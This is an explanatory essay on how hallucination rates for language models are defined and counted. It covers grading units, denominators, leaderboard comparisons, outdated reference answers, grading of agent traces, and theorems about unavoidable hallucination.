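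In another of Reiter's examples, a basketball report said, "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Readers disagreed about whether this was a hallucination, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others only two. Suppose the center scored 20 of the team's 100 points, the power forward 22 and the small forward 15. The three players together scored 57, a majority, but the center and power forward alone scored 42. Better evidence wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the readers already agree about what happened in the game.

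If an evaluator exempts vague statements, a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing "near the station" instead of "400 metres from the station". Hedging also lowers the rate under HalluScore's rule.

### Misleading truths and missing facts

Reiter also quotes a report with the sentences "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the opposing team. A grader who checks for false claims would pass the sentence about Thomas, as would one who compares it with the official score sheet, but most readers would assume that Thomas played for the Grizzlies.

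Reiter thinks any statement that leads the reader to believe something false should count as a hallucination, even if the statement is literally true. This is close to what users care about, but it means the grader has to predict what readers will assume. A fan who already knew which team Thomas played for wouldn't be misled. An evaluator who adopts Reiter's rule should say who the expected readers are.

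A grader's verdict on a statement that is likely but not certain, given the source, also depends on what the grader knows. A reader gives a medical example in a comment below Reiter's post. A summary can add that a patient depends on insulin if the patient's notes mention type 1 diabetes, but not if they mention type 2, because many people with type 2 don't need insulin. A grader without medical knowledge might pass both additions or fail both. The reader also points out that some inferences, such as that the patient has one heart, are so ordinary that nobody writes them down.

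Omissions are harder to include in a rate because there's no sentence to grade. Suppose a summary of a medical consultation gets every detail right but leaves out the patient's allergy to penicillin. A rate based on claims won't reflect this omission, so the evaluator needs a separate list of what the answer should contain. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test on long medical records that penalizes omissions. An answer passes only if at least two of three judge models find that it is complete and that no claim in it contradicts the record. But the pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model invents things or leaves them out.

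A checklist can also exclude false statements that nobody meant to excuse. In GDP.pdf, another test that Artificial Analysis runs, models answer questions about long professional documents. A judge model receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document, so a made-up figure can lower the score only if one of the criteria covers it. In the company's AA-Briefcase test of office work, judge models don't receive the files that a report cites and are told to check only that each citation is present, specific and well formed. A specific, well-formed citation to a page that doesn't support the claim would pass that check, but would count as a hallucination in HalluHard.

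### Splitting an answer into claims

Once the evaluator has chosen which statements to grade, the error rate depends on how the grader divides them into claims. Suppose a model writes, "The museum opened in 1904 and has a café on the second floor," but the museum opened in 1905. One grader might count two claims, one about the opening and one about the café, and mark half of them false. Another might count four: there is a museum, it opened in 1904, it has a café, and the café is on the second floor. That grader would mark only a quarter of them false.

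Reiter notes that the number of errors can also be ambiguous. Suppose the basketball report had said, "Isaiah Thomas scored 18 points for the Grizzlies." There are two valid ways to correct this. An editor could change the name to Marc Gasol, which counts as one error, or keep the name and change both the number of points and the team, which counts as two.

Splitting can also hide errors that depend on two sentences together. "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points" is misleading only when it comes straight after a sentence about the Grizzlies, so a grader who sees each claim separately will pass it. Contradictions have the same problem. Reiter cites a medical summary that includes both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". Without the patient's record, a grader has to see both claims to tell that at least one is false. A grader who spots the contradiction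 must still decide whether to count one false claim or two.

### Rates per claim and per answer

An evaluator can report the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. The second figure is usually much larger. If an answer has n claims, and each has an independent chance q of being false, the chance that the answer contains at least one falsehood is

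$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With ten claims and a 2% chance of error for each, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The same model could therefore have a hallucination rate of 2% or 18%. The gap grows with the length of the answer:

| Claims in each answer | False claims | Answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |

A model that knows little about a subject tends to get several things wrong in the same answer, so in practice errors aren't independent. Suppose 100 answers have ten claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims, or 2%, are false. If every false claim is in a different answer, 20% of answers contain a falsehood. If all of them are in two answers, only 2% do.

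OpenAI has reported both kinds of rate. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports the figures below from one of OpenAI's system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and a judge model with web access.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
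|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's rate was 47% lower per claim and 34% lower per answer than GPT-5.1's, and 27% lower per claim and 21% lower per answer than GPT-5's. A company could truthfully advertise any of these four numbers, which is much the same problem as with the 40% reduction that Liu and colleagues used as an example of an unclear claim.

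If the errors were independent and all major, GPT-5.2's two rates would fit answers of seven or eight claims each. The real answers could easily have had more claims if the errors were concentrated in a few answers, or if many errors were too minor to count in the right-hand column.

The choice of unit affects comparisons between models when some write more than others. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models on 2,170 questions about images and used several measures. One labels each whole answer as hallucinated or not, and the rate is the share of answers with that label. Another splits the answer y into claims and calculates

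$$\text{BHR}(y) = \frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that are unsupported or contradicted}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

Gemini models, which tended to write long answers, looked worse when the researchers graded whole answers. When the researchers graded individual claims, Gemini didn't seem much more prone to fabrication than GPT models.

The whole-answer measure, though, marks an answer as a hallucination only if it resembles a wrong answer that annotators listed beforehand. By the published formula, an answer with a mistake nobody anticipated counts as sound. The questions have an average of 0.84 listed wrong answers, so some have none, and it isn't clear how an answer to one of those could be marked as a hallucination.

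Answer length also matters when comparing languages. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) found that models produced more hallucinated text in languages that are common online, because their answers in those languages were longer. After adjusting for length, it found no apparent link between a language's hallucination rate and how much of it is online, according to the abstract as quoted by Lenz, a fact-checking site.

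Developers can lower a model's rate per answer by making it write less, and its rate per claim by making it add obvious truths. Neither change makes the model more accurate. Someone who will forward an answer without checking it needs the rate per answer, which shows how likely the answer is to contain a mistake. An editor who checks every claim anyway may care more about the rate per claim, which helps estimate how many will need correcting.

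Neither rate reflects how much harm an error does. Reiter gives the example of a medical consultation summary. Wrongly saying that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, but wrongly saying this about the patient's wife probably won't change the patient's care. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations can be preferable if fewer of them are damaging. According to Qi and colleagues, early sets of labelled summaries mostly used yes-or-no labels, which gave little information about severity, and later sets added more detailed types.

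Zhou and colleagues deal with this by giving each question a risk score r from 1 to 5 and calculating a weighted average:

$$M_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum r_x M(x)}{\sum r_x}$$

Here M(x) is the hallucination score for question x. Suppose a test has five questions with a risk of 5 and five with a risk of 1. A model that hallucinates on three of the low-risk questions has an ordinary rate of 30% but a weighted rate of 3/30, or 10%. A model that hallucinates on two of the high-risk questions has an ordinary rate of 20% and a weighted rate of 10/30, or 33%. The weights change which model looks safer, so readers need to know who chose them.

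A stricter option is to give a document no credit if it contains even one serious error, regardless of how well it meets the other requirements. Artificial Analysis does this for "material" hallucinations in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. That seems right for a court filing, though the graders have to agree on what is material.

### What the total includes

Even when the verdicts are settled, the choice of total can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with these results:

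| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 36 | 20 |
| Abstained | 4 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 36% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 37.5% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 28.6% |

B's rate of false answers is much lower than A's as a share of all questions, slightly higher as a share of attempted questions, and far lower as a share of questions not answered correctly. For a person who has just received an answer, the share of attempted questions is the useful rate because it estimates how likely that answer is to be wrong. A company that wants to know how many false answers its chatbot will give customers needs the share of all questions. The share of questions not answered correctly shows how often a model says something false instead of abstaining when it can't give the right answer,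 and A nearly always says something false.

This last rate can rise when a model becomes more useful to its users and fall when it becomes less useful. If A learned the answers to the four questions it had declined, it would have 64 right and 36 wrong, and its rate would rise from 90% to 100%, even though it hadn't made any new mistakes. If it instead forgot 20 of the answers it had known and abstained on those questions, it would have 40 right, 36 wrong and 24 abstentions, and its rate would fall to 60%.

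The page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, uses this kind of total for its hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A partly correct answer adds to the total but doesn't count as a hallucination, so it lowers the rate. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On that score A gets 24 and B gets 10.

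The company's overall Intelligence Index combines accuracy and hallucination differently. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A would get 6.0 points for accuracy and 0.5 for avoiding hallucination, or 6.5 in total. B would get 3.0 and 3.6, or about 6.6. B therefore scores slightly higher here, although the company's net score puts it well behind.

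### What laboratories and leaderboards report

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version of that test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics including law, health and software engineering. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it because the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the grader on 6 August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

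For its leaderboard, Vectara has models summarize articles that it doesn't publish, and scores each summary with its own grading program. A summary that scores below 0.5 out of 1 counts as a hallucination. The FACTS Grounding test described earlier instead reports the share of answers that pass.

| Test | What the model works from | Unit | Grader | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Memory, with no tools | One short answer | GPT-5.6 Luna | Questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% (the lowest) |
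| Vectara's leaderboard | A supplied article | One summary | Vectara's program | Summaries | Amazon Nova Micro, 5.5% in March 2026 |
| FACTS Grounding | A supplied document | One whole answer | Judge models | All requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.9% passed in 2025 |
| OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 | Prompts like real ChatGPT conversations | Claims and answers | A judge model with web access | All claims, or all answers | 0.8% or 5.8% |

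The example figures for Gemini 4 Argon and Amazon Nova Micro are similar, but they don't show that the two models hallucinate about equally often. One measures wrong answers to hard questions answered from memory, and the other measures summaries with unsupported content.

It also helps to read AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate alongside its other scores. Gemini 4 Carbon, on its high setting, has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1, on its maximum setting, has a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%. These figures are enough to work out roughly how each model answered:

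| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

Gemini has the lower error rate whichever total we use, but the size of the difference varies. Out of every 100 questions, Claude gets about nine more right and about 17 more wrong. It would be the better choice only for someone who gains nearly twice as much from a right answer as they lose from a wrong one. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, showed a similar pattern. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy and net score but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

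Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Anthropic emphasizes a net score in its own tests. It was the main measure for three sets of questions that Claude Mythos Preview had to answer without tools, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card lists factual hallucinations, false premises (questions that assume something untrue) and input hallucinations under separate headings. Separating them makes it easier to see which problem a new model has improved on, but there's no single Anthropic hallucination rate to compare with Vectara's.

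A net score can stay almost the same while a model's behaviour changes. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was only slightly lower, but its wrong answers must have risen both as a share of all questions and as a share of questions not answered correctly. Users who can't check answers have reason to care about that increase, but the net score doesn't show it.

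For some figures, outsiders can't easily find out what the rule was. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had carried out its evaluations, and they mentioned the company's internal hallucination benchmark. Fortune also quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement of the model: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

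Effort here means how much computing the model uses on a question. Choosing the best score for each measure across effort levels can make a model look better than it is at any one level. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and wrong on 10% at low effort, and right on 75% and wrong on 20% at high effort. A company that picked the best figure for each measure would report 75% right and 10% wrong, a combination the model doesn't achieve at either level. Artificial Analysis avoids this by listing effort levels as separate entries.

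### One model, 94% and 8.6%

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, a rate of 94% on AA-Omniscience in April. A table of published scores compiled by Suprmind lists its rate on Vectara's leaderboard as 8.6%.

Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. V4 Pro's net score of −10 and its 94% hallucination rate together imply that it got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong, with few partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate would have been about 53% if Artificial Analysis had divided by all questions, as Vectara divides by all summaries.

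That still leaves a large gap between 53% and 8.6%, and the difference between the tasks is probably the main reason. Vectara gives the model an article that contains everything it needs, while on AA-Omniscience it has to remember the answer or admit that it can't. V4 Pro rarely admits this, which hurts it badly on a test of memory but makes little difference when the article supplies the facts. The questions on AA-Omniscience are also meant to be hard, and the two tests have different graders.

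The rules for extra details don't explain the gap. Vectara applies the strict source-based rule, and a summary gives a model many chances to add something, both of which would tend to raise Vectara's figure. Someone could test how much the source text matters by giving V4 Pro the AA-Omniscience questions again with a passage containing each answer, while keeping the grader and the total the same.

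The April results also show why a higher hallucination rate needn't mean more errors. Artificial Analysis reported that V4 Pro had a higher rate than DeepSeek V3.2 but a net score 11 points better, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. If V3.2's rate was between about 79% and 94%, V4 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than V3.2.

### Should there be one headline rate?

A buyer comparing 30 models can't weigh five hallucination rates for each. A single agreed rate would be easier to use, and it would be harder for developers to publish only the rate that makes their model look best. Governments similarly publish a headline unemployment rate. It usually leaves out people who have given up looking for work, both from the unemployed and from the total, but it's still useful because the rule stays the same from month to month.

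A fixed rule can also give consistent results across different questions from the same pool. When Artificial Analysis launched the new version of AA-Omniscience, it compared 86 models' net scores on the published questions with their scores on the private ones. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

But that consistency holds only for one task and one way of scoring. A law firm that wants software to summarize contracts would learn little from V4 Pro's 94%, and the 8.6% would badly mislead a student who asks it history questions without a search tool. Neither could easily interpret an average of the two rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both leaderboards in its section on factuality. Agreement on a single test doesn't seem close. Of the 105 automatic methods that Qi and colleagues surveyed, 46.7% came with their own datasets.

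A headline rate is still useful if the counting rule appears next to it. "Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%" is easy to misread as meaning that 11% of its answers are false. A longer but clearer version is "Without tools, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right."

For tests with short answers, evaluators could settle most arguments about which total to divide by if they published the number of right, wrong, partial and declined answers. Anyone could then calculate the rate they needed. For long answers, evaluators would also need to publish the list of claims, so readers could see how they had split each answer.

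## When the verdict is fixed

A verdict on a model's answer can go out of date. A model may name a town's mayor correctly in March, but the same answer may be wrong in September because the town has a new mayor. An evaluation can therefore set the date on which a claim has to be true. If a model works in many steps, the evaluation can also set the point at which a mistake counts, since the model may correct it before finishing. It can also limit how long the grader has to decide.

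### The date on which a claim must be true

Suppose an evaluator writes the test question "Who is the mayor of Millbrook?" in January 2025 and stores the answer "Ana Ruiz". Tom Hale replaces Ruiz on 1 June, but nobody updates the test.

| Answer | Date of answer | Verdict by the stored answer | Verdict by the facts that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana Ruiz" | 1 March 2025 | right | right |
| "Ana Ruiz" | 1 September 2025 | right | wrong |
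| "Tom Hale" | 1 September 2025 | wrong | right |

If the test has 100 such questions and 20 of the offices have changed hands, a model that gives all the old names has a hallucination rate of 0% by the stored answers and 20% by the current facts. The rates are reversed for a model that gives all the current names.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often this happens in five popular tests. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. In four of the tests, between 24% and 37% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. One test, SelfAware, still listed China as the most populous country, though India had overtaken it.

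The reported mismatch for the fifth test, BoolQ, is 64%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched both the stored answer and the current one on about 61% of BoolQ's changeable questions, so the stored and current answers should have differed on at most about 39%.

The choice of date changed the models' scores and their order. These are the results for four of the eight models on the changeable questions in Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google:

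| Model | Right by stored answers | Right by current answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.9% (1st) | 37.0% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6% (2nd) | 22.7% (3rd) |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.1% (3rd) | 17.0% (8th) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.9% (6th) | 24.2% (2nd) |

GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama 3.1 8B grew from about 1 point to 14. On 24% of these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that was marked wrong because it didn't match the stored answer.

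The effect on the whole test is much smaller, because only about 10% of Natural Questions can go out of date. Correcting the references would raise GPT-4o-mini's overall score by about 1.3 points. Some corrections may also be wrong, since people who checked 105 of the search results judged about 90% accurate. Stale references therefore matter most when comparing models on recent events.

References can also be wrong from the start. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares ten fact-checking models before and after its researchers corrected faulty labels and removed ambiguous examples. Four models with similar scores changed places in the ranking.

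The simplest way to keep a question's correct answer from changing is to include a date, as in "Who was mayor of Millbrook on 1 March 2025?" SimpleQA instead uses facts that shouldn't change, but it can't show whether a model is up to date. The prompts in *HoH* (2025), a test of how outdated documents affect answers, include today's date and request an answer current on that date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) uses two reference answers for each question, one current and one superseded, and a judge model labels each response as timely, superseded or unclear.

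A separate label for outdated answers is useful because they need a different remedy from invented ones, as Bang and colleagues argued with their example of the Olympic host. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly separates "stale recall" from "confabulation".

Judging an answer as of a certain date can also conflict with judging it by its source, because an answer taken from an old passage can be fully supported by that passage and still be out of date. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and some of the passages are out of date. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answers 4 percentage points more often than with the stored ones when it wasn't given the passages, but it agreed with the stored answers 15 points more often when it was.

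### Mistakes that a model corrects

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and evaluators can read the record of those steps, called a trace. They disagree about whether a harmless mistake partway through should count.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, studied agents that operate phones and computers by looking at screenshots. A judge model grades one step at a time, including the agent's reasoning and its chosen action. Under the labelling rule, an error doesn't count as a hallucination if the agent corrects it or if it doesn't affect the decision. If an agent writes one set of screen coordinates in its reasoning but clicks on another, the mismatch is acceptable as long as the click lands on the right button. An agent that clicks on empty space because it "sees" a back arrow there has hallucinated.

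Jin and colleagues first tested possible judges on cases they had labelled themselves. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, chose an acceptable label about 81% of the time. It then found hallucinations in 41% to 58% of the steps by three small agents, and in 21% to 25% after the researchers had trained the agents further on 9,000 examples. Agents tend to get these requests wrong, so the rates are higher than ordinary users would see. The rates also depend on the judge. Before the extra training, Gemini found hallucinations in 54% of the steps by one agent, GUI-Owl, while another judge found them in 39%.

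Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) label whole traces in *Beyond Final Answers*. They collected 225 traces from six model configurations working on 42 simulated maintenance tasks, such as looking for anomalies in an industrial chiller's sensor data. Their formal definition counts a trace as hallucinated if any step departs from the evidence, the task or the agent's assigned role. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the traces, and a judge model found them in 79.1%. The human and model labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.456.

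But the reviewers weren't quite following the formal definition. Under their instructions, self-correction counts as sensible reasoning, not hallucination. The judge model's prompt doesn't include this exemption, which may explain some of the 36 traces that only the judge flagged. Badave and colleagues mention other causes, such as the judge mislabeling simple repetition as hallucination.

This invented trace shows how the rules differ. A user asks an agent to go to a shop's website and move a delivery to 20 May.

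| Step | HalluClear | *Beyond Final Answers*, formal rule | *Beyond Final Answers*, reviewers' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes "30 May", rereads the request, corrects this to 20 May and opens the order | fine | hallucination | fine |
| 2. Describes the blue "Edit" button as green, but clicks it | fine | hallucination | probably a hallucination |
| 3. Selects 21 May, believing it to be 20 May | hallucination | hallucination | fine, because of step 4 |
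| 4. Notices the wrong date, selects 20 May and saves | fine | fine | fine |

HalluClear's rule gives a rate of one step in four. The formal rule in *Beyond Final Answers* fails the whole trace, and any one of the first three steps would be enough to fail it. The reviewers would probably fail it too, but only because of the button, since their instructions excuse corrected mistakes and don't mention harmless ones.

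HalluClear isn't always more lenient. Its judges see only one step, so they can excuse a mistake the agent corrects within that step but not one it corrects in the next.

### The final answer or every step

The delivery ends up on the right day, so a grader who looked only at the result would find nothing wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of rule in *AgentHallu*, counting a run as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong. They then attribute the hallucination to the earliest step whose correction would have made that answer right.

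A good argument for grading the result is that people can do it consistently. Liu, Yang and colleagues' annotators labelled 693 traces averaging 7.6 steps each. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. The second task is much harder for models. The best of the 13 tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated traces. Grading the result also avoids penalizing a model for trying an idea, finding that it is wrong and dropping it.

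The main argument against judging the answer alone is that an answer can be right by luck. In one of Badave and colleagues' traces, the anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the agent still reported finding anomalies in the chiller's water flow. If the chiller did have anomalies that week, a grader who saw only the answer would pass it.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, show that models often reach right answers through doubtful steps. They tested 11 models on 7,031 questions about medical images and separately graded how the models described the image, recalled medical knowledge and combined the two. On one set of radiology questions, Qwen3-VL-32B got 78.6% right, but the judge model found hallucinations in 47.8% of its image descriptions. By the judge's count, at least 26% of its answers were right despite a faulty description, even if every wrong answer also had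 one. The true share could be lower, because the judge compared each description with one written by another model, and two descriptions of a scan can differ without either being wrong.

Grading the stages also helps developers decide what to fix. MedGemma-4B and InternVL3.5-8B each got 53–54% of the questions right on average. But when the researchers supplied the correct description and medical knowledge, MedGemma still hallucinated at the last stage 30.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for InternVL.

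A grader who checks only the outcome misses more on some tasks than on others. Badave and colleagues' data suggest that a check for task completion would have caught nearly all of the hallucinated traces, although the researchers argue that such checks overlook many failures. Reviewers found hallucinations in 2.3% of the traces in which the agent completed its task and in 90.0% of the others. These percentages imply that a grader who failed every incomplete task would have agreed with the reviewers on about 92% of the traces. Most disagreements would have been over agents that failed without making anything up. On these tasks, then, reading every step mainly showed where and how the agent went wrong.

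Grading the final answer seems best for comparing models on questions with known answers, where the steps affect nobody. Grading every step is better for debugging, and for agents that spend money, delete files or send messages. For those agents, whether a mistake can be undone may matter more than whether the agent corrected it. In the delivery example, choosing 21 May was harmless because the agent hadn't saved it. If the website had immediately sent the courier that date, the mistake should have counted even though the agent fixed it a moment later.

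### When the grader can't decide in time

A grader will leave some claims undecided if it has a fixed decision window, as in *Definability, Compression, and Truth in a Layered Account of Computation*, or a cap on the number of searches. The grading program in *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gets five rounds of web searches for each claim, then labels the claim supported, unsupported or undecidable.

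How the evaluator counts the undecided claims can change which model looks better. Suppose two models make 100 claims each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 84 | 72 |
| False | 12 | 8 |
| Undecided | 4 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate if undecided claims count as true | 12% | 8% |
| Rate if they count as false | 16% | 28% |
| Rate if they are left ungraded | 12.5% | 10% |

B has the lower rate unless undecided claims count as false, in which case its rate is nearly twice A's.

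Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found a similar pattern with two models from 2024. On their hardest prompts, the program found support for 70.1% of the claims by Llama 3.1 70B and 68.6% of those by Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model had fewer unsupported claims but more undecidable ones, partly because it used more subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known". Counting the undecidable claims as true would have given the larger model the higher score.

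To choose prompts for their test, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use a compromise that gives an undecidable claim half the weight of an unsupported one:

$$H = \frac{\text{unsupported} + 0.5 \times \text{undecidable}}{\sqrt{\text{all checkable claims}}}$$

If "false" in the example means unsupported, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.8. Because of the square root, an answer with four times as many claims and the same mix of verdicts gets twice the score, so the score isn't a rate.

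Leaving undecided claims out of the total favours a model whose inventions are hard to check. A search can easily show that a model gave the wrong date for someone's doctorate, but it will seldom show that the person has no interest in photography. Counting undecided claims as false removes this advantage, but it penalizes true statements about obscure subjects. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) take this approach. Their grading program checks each claim against ten web search results, and they report the share of claims it finds supported. A claim that the results can't settle therefore lowers this share as much as a false one. This measure suits a user who needs to be able to confirm what a model writes, but it doesn't estimate how much is false.

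Another way to reduce the number of undecided claims is to have several people look for evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which covers 1,913 claims, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information" when annotators differ, because it comes with evidence. This makes sense if one annotator found a page that the others missed. But if that annotator misread the page, the others' verdicts of "not enough information" can't correct the mistake.

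More time would settle only some of the undecided claims, and some questions could not be settled by any procedure, however long it ran. An evaluator could measure how much the deadline matters by giving the grader several times as long on a sample of the undecided claims. If most of the sample turned out to be false, counting undecided claims as true would make the published hallucination rate much too low.

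## What theorems on unavoidable hallucination assume

Since 2024, several papers have proved theorems that seem to show that language models must hallucinate, while others have argued that they needn't. The theorems are compatible because they define hallucination differently. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything would be useless, but it hallucinates under only some of the definitions.

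### One right answer for every input

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f on at least one input, however much training it has had. By this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is the one correct output, so a model that always abstains hallucinates on almost every input. An early version of the paper nevertheless calls "I don't know" the only reliable answer to problems beyond a model's computing power.

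The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on. The same model before and after more training counts as two models.
2. List all possible inputs in the same way.
3. Make a table of every model's answer to every input, and mark the diagonal, where model 0 meets input 0, model 1 meets input 1, and so on.
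4. Define the correct answer to each input as something other than the answer on the diagonal.

In this small example the answers are numbers, and the correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **7** | 4 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **5** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 1 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Model 0 is wrong about input 0, model 1 about input 1, and so on down the list. The list can be infinite if a program could generate it. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to input i that differs from the answers of models 0 to i. In the table, it could be one more than the largest of those answers, which gives 8, 6 and 10. Model 0 is then wrong about every input, and model 1 about every input from 1 onwards.

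The proof is valid, but it constructs a truth to contradict every model on the list. A program that isn't on the list could get every answer right by looking up the diagonal and adding one. So the theorem shows that no single model can be right under every possible truth, which is a good reason not to expect a perfect general problem solver. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong under the truth we have. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but the real world needn't contain a truth designed to contradict a particular model.

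The early version of the paper also includes an experiment in which models had to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. GPT-4 succeeded with strings of six letters and failed with seven. The theory predicts that models will fail eventually, because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter. But the seven-letter list has only 128 strings, or 896 letters, which was well within the length of text GPT-4 could handle, so something other than the theorem must explain why it failed so early.

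### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The diagonal argument still works when an input has more than one correct output. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) allow each input to have a set of acceptable outputs. If mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms can't settle a question, for instance, an explanation of that fact could be acceptable. They prove that these sets can still be chosen so that every model gives unacceptable outputs for infinitely many inputs. The sets can't all include "I don't know", though, because a model that always abstained would then never hallucinate.

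Suzuki and colleagues' main result is more encouraging. They prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. This probability can be small even when a model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth gives users a wrong answer only about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithms rather than the limit shown by the diagonal argument.

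This is a convincing reply to anyone who cites the diagonal argument to explain a chatbot's mistakes. It's less helpful to a developer, because "enough" data could be far more than anyone could collect. The result assumes nothing about patterns in language or in the truth. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Real training relies on patterns so that the model doesn't need to see nearly every likely question.

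### When the system can abstain

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers yes-or-no questions and counts only a wrong definite answer as a hallucination, so a system that always abstains never hallucinates.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. A system that has to answer yes or no to every such question will get some wrong, even though nobody chose the correct answers to make it fail.

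Once a system can abstain, the main issue is how many questions it can answer without hallucinating. OpenAI's researchers describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to anything else. Imamura shows that such a system can't always be extended to cover every question that has a provable answer.

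The argument depends on computably inseparable sets. Two sets with no members in common are computably inseparable if no program that always finishes can answer "yes" for every member of the first and "no" for every member of the second. The program may give any answer for anything outside the two sets.

One example is the arithmetic statements that the standard axioms can prove and those they can disprove. The system can abstain on statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose a system F always responds, answers "yes" to every provable statement and answers "no" to every disprovable one. A logician can use a technique due to Kurt Gödel to write an arithmetic statement R that is equivalent to "F does not answer 'yes' to R".

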